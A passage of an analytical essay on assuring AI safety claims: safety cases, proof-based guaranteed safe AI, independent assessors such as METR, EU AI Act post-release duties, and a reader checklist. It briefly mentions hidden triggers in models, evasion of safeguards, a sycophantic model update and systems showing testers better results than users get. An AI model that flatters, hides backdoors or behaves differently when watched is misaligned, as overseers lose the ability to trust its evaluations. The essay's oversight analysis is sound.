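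Critics of safety cases worry that the people who write them want a particular answer. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and so had not looked hard enough for dangers. An AI developer that has already spent heavily on a model has an obvious reason to make the same assumption. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is weak evidence on whether Claude can be trusted.

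A safety case should also state the scope of its evidence. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, according to the list of corrections in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the first version could have assumed that the full system had been tested, just as a depositor who hears that a protocol "is audited" could assume that the audit covered all of it.

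A safety case is more useful than a rating alone, because readers can dispute one claim at a time and the developer can revise the case when something goes wrong. The incidents of 2026 changed Anthropic's rating. A stronger case would state in advance which results would change the rating again.

### Proof-based assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can never give enough confidence in a very capable AI system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A developer could also have hidden a trigger in a model, which would be practically impossible for testers to find unless they already knew it. The paper compares today's testing to bridge-building in the 1870s, before engineers had good theory, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years.

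"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three components. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation will ever occur or an upper limit on the probability of one. The guarantee covers the whole system, including any hardware and software around the AI.

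In a warehouse, for example, the world model would predict how a robot and nearby people move, and the specification might require the chance of a collision to stay below one in a million per hour. The verifier would have to show that the robot meets this limit, and software could block any movement without that guarantee. If the world model did not account for a worker tripping, the guarantee would not cover that case.

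Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. The most serious threats from AI involve systems such as human biology and society, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. Even with a sound proof, the world model or the specification may therefore be wrong. Certora's work on Balancer is a small example, since it used a simplified model and checked properties that were too weak.

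Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In their definition, they allow several world models at once to reflect uncertainty, and they ask for cautious models that include more possible effects than will occur. This makes a guarantee more trustworthy, but a model that is cautious about everything may rule out useful actions along with dangerous ones. Caution also doesn't help with effects nobody thought to include.

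*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) later proposed that agents learn world models that software can analyze formally, and that they keep checking and refining these models as they gain experience. It cites research in which the error of a learned model could be measured, and proposes detecting and correcting departures from the specification. This answers the complaint that nobody can tell how wrong a model is, but only for situations the agents have experienced. The catastrophes that worry Dickson are by nature ones that nobody has data on. The paper describes a research vision and does not yet provide such guarantees for a model like Claude.

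AI is also making proofs easier to produce, as at Miden. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 formalized the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But this doesn't resolve Dickson's objection, because the world model and the specification can still be wrong.

Proofs are therefore most promising for the ordinary software around a model. A developer could prove that a sandbox's rules allow no connection to the internet, a clear property of a well-understood system. Someone would still have to check that the running sandbox used those rules, since the fault in Anthropic's tests was in the configuration.

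### Outside assessors

In principle, outside assessors can examine both the argument and the evidence that a company keeps private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its agreement with METR, which took effect in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also gives details of Anthropic's terms.

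| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams | Assessors from all four organizations are embedded in the company |
| Scope | Assessments of the risks from Anthropic's models | Agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
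| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

The terms are broadly similar, and both companies keep control over what counts as confidential. OpenAI's use of four organizations makes it less likely that one assessor's blind spot will go unnoticed, though gaps can appear between their scopes, as they did between Balancer's auditors. Anthropic's METR team seems better placed to follow a problem wherever it leads.

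Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion and little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers advance faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from this assessment, a broader right than redacting only the set categories that EconoTimes reports.

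METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This right to disclose is valuable because readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons.

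METR's reports on particular models are narrow in scope. METR (2026) examined only Mythos 5.2's ability to speed up AI research. It tested an early snapshot, using API access and some information from Anthropic, and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days and states in the equivalent report that it did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

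The system cards are easy to misread on this point. In the summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about AI research, then gives the low rating for alignment risk in the next sentence. The wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could think METR had endorsed both. METR has reviewed Anthropic's alignment arguments on other occasions. For its review of the company's 2025 pilot risk report, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such reviews are much better evidence for the rating than tests of research ability, if they cover the current argument.

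Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic socially, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

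The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, who have legal authority. METR can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to stop anything. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR doesn't accept payment for its pre-release evaluations of Claude models, whereas DeFi auditors usually depend on their clients' fees. METR has also published facts awkward for the companies, including the extent of Anthropic's redactions and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. An assessor without legal power can still be useful to readers, as long as nobody presents it as a regulator.

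According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, believes that assessors also need suitable expertise and consistent methods, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. An assessor who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, as with the faults in Claude Code.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded assessors, covering the assessors' funding and independence. If a government paid the assessors and guaranteed their access, that would answer much of Gyges's criticism.

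### What EU law requires after release

The European Union already requires developers to keep some of their safety claims up to date. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

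The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, explains how developers can meet these duties. A developer that signs it must monitor its models after release and update its safety report to the EU's AI Office when it has reason to think the original justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. It must generally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The first report of a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

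A company that modifies another company's model may become responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally counts as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most customers who adapt a model use far less.

Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The provider must monitor the system throughout its life and have it reassessed after a "substantial modification". This means a change to the system's intended purpose, or one that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects its legal compliance. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A buyer should check which date applies to a given system.

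These duties address several of the failures seen in DeFi, particularly claims that nobody revisited after launch, but they would not have caught everything. The server faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 probably would not count as a substantial modification, because they changed neither the model nor its purpose. The full safety reports also go to the AI Office, not the public, so customers depend on officials to read them critically.

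### A checklist for readers

A reader with only public documents can ask these questions about an AI developer's claim. Each would have exposed a failure in an earlier case.

- **What event would prove the claim false?** The DAO's terms gave the code complete authority, so members could not agree on whether a theft had occurred.
- **Is the tested version the one that customers use?** Auditors had not read most of the live code behind Nomad's theft, and many of Anthropic's staff were not using the public version of Claude Code.
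- **Could the tested property hold while users come to harm?** Balancer's proven properties would have held even with an empty pool.
- **What did the reviewers leave out?** Veil Cash's faulty verifier was outside the scope of its audit.
- **Who checked the facts that the tests took for granted?** Nobody confirmed that Claude's security exercises were closed off from the internet.
- **Could the system give testers better results than it gives everyone else?** The tampered servers in the KelpDAO theft deceived LayerZero's monitoring tools in this way.
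- **Did anyone follow up the warnings that had no number attached?** OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic update, and Trail of Bits could not put a severity on Balancer's rounding problem.
- **After a change, did anyone recheck the whole system?** Euler's donation function looked harmless to anyone who read only the new lines.
- **Who can stop the system, and how quickly?** Nobody could stop the thefts from Aztec Connect.
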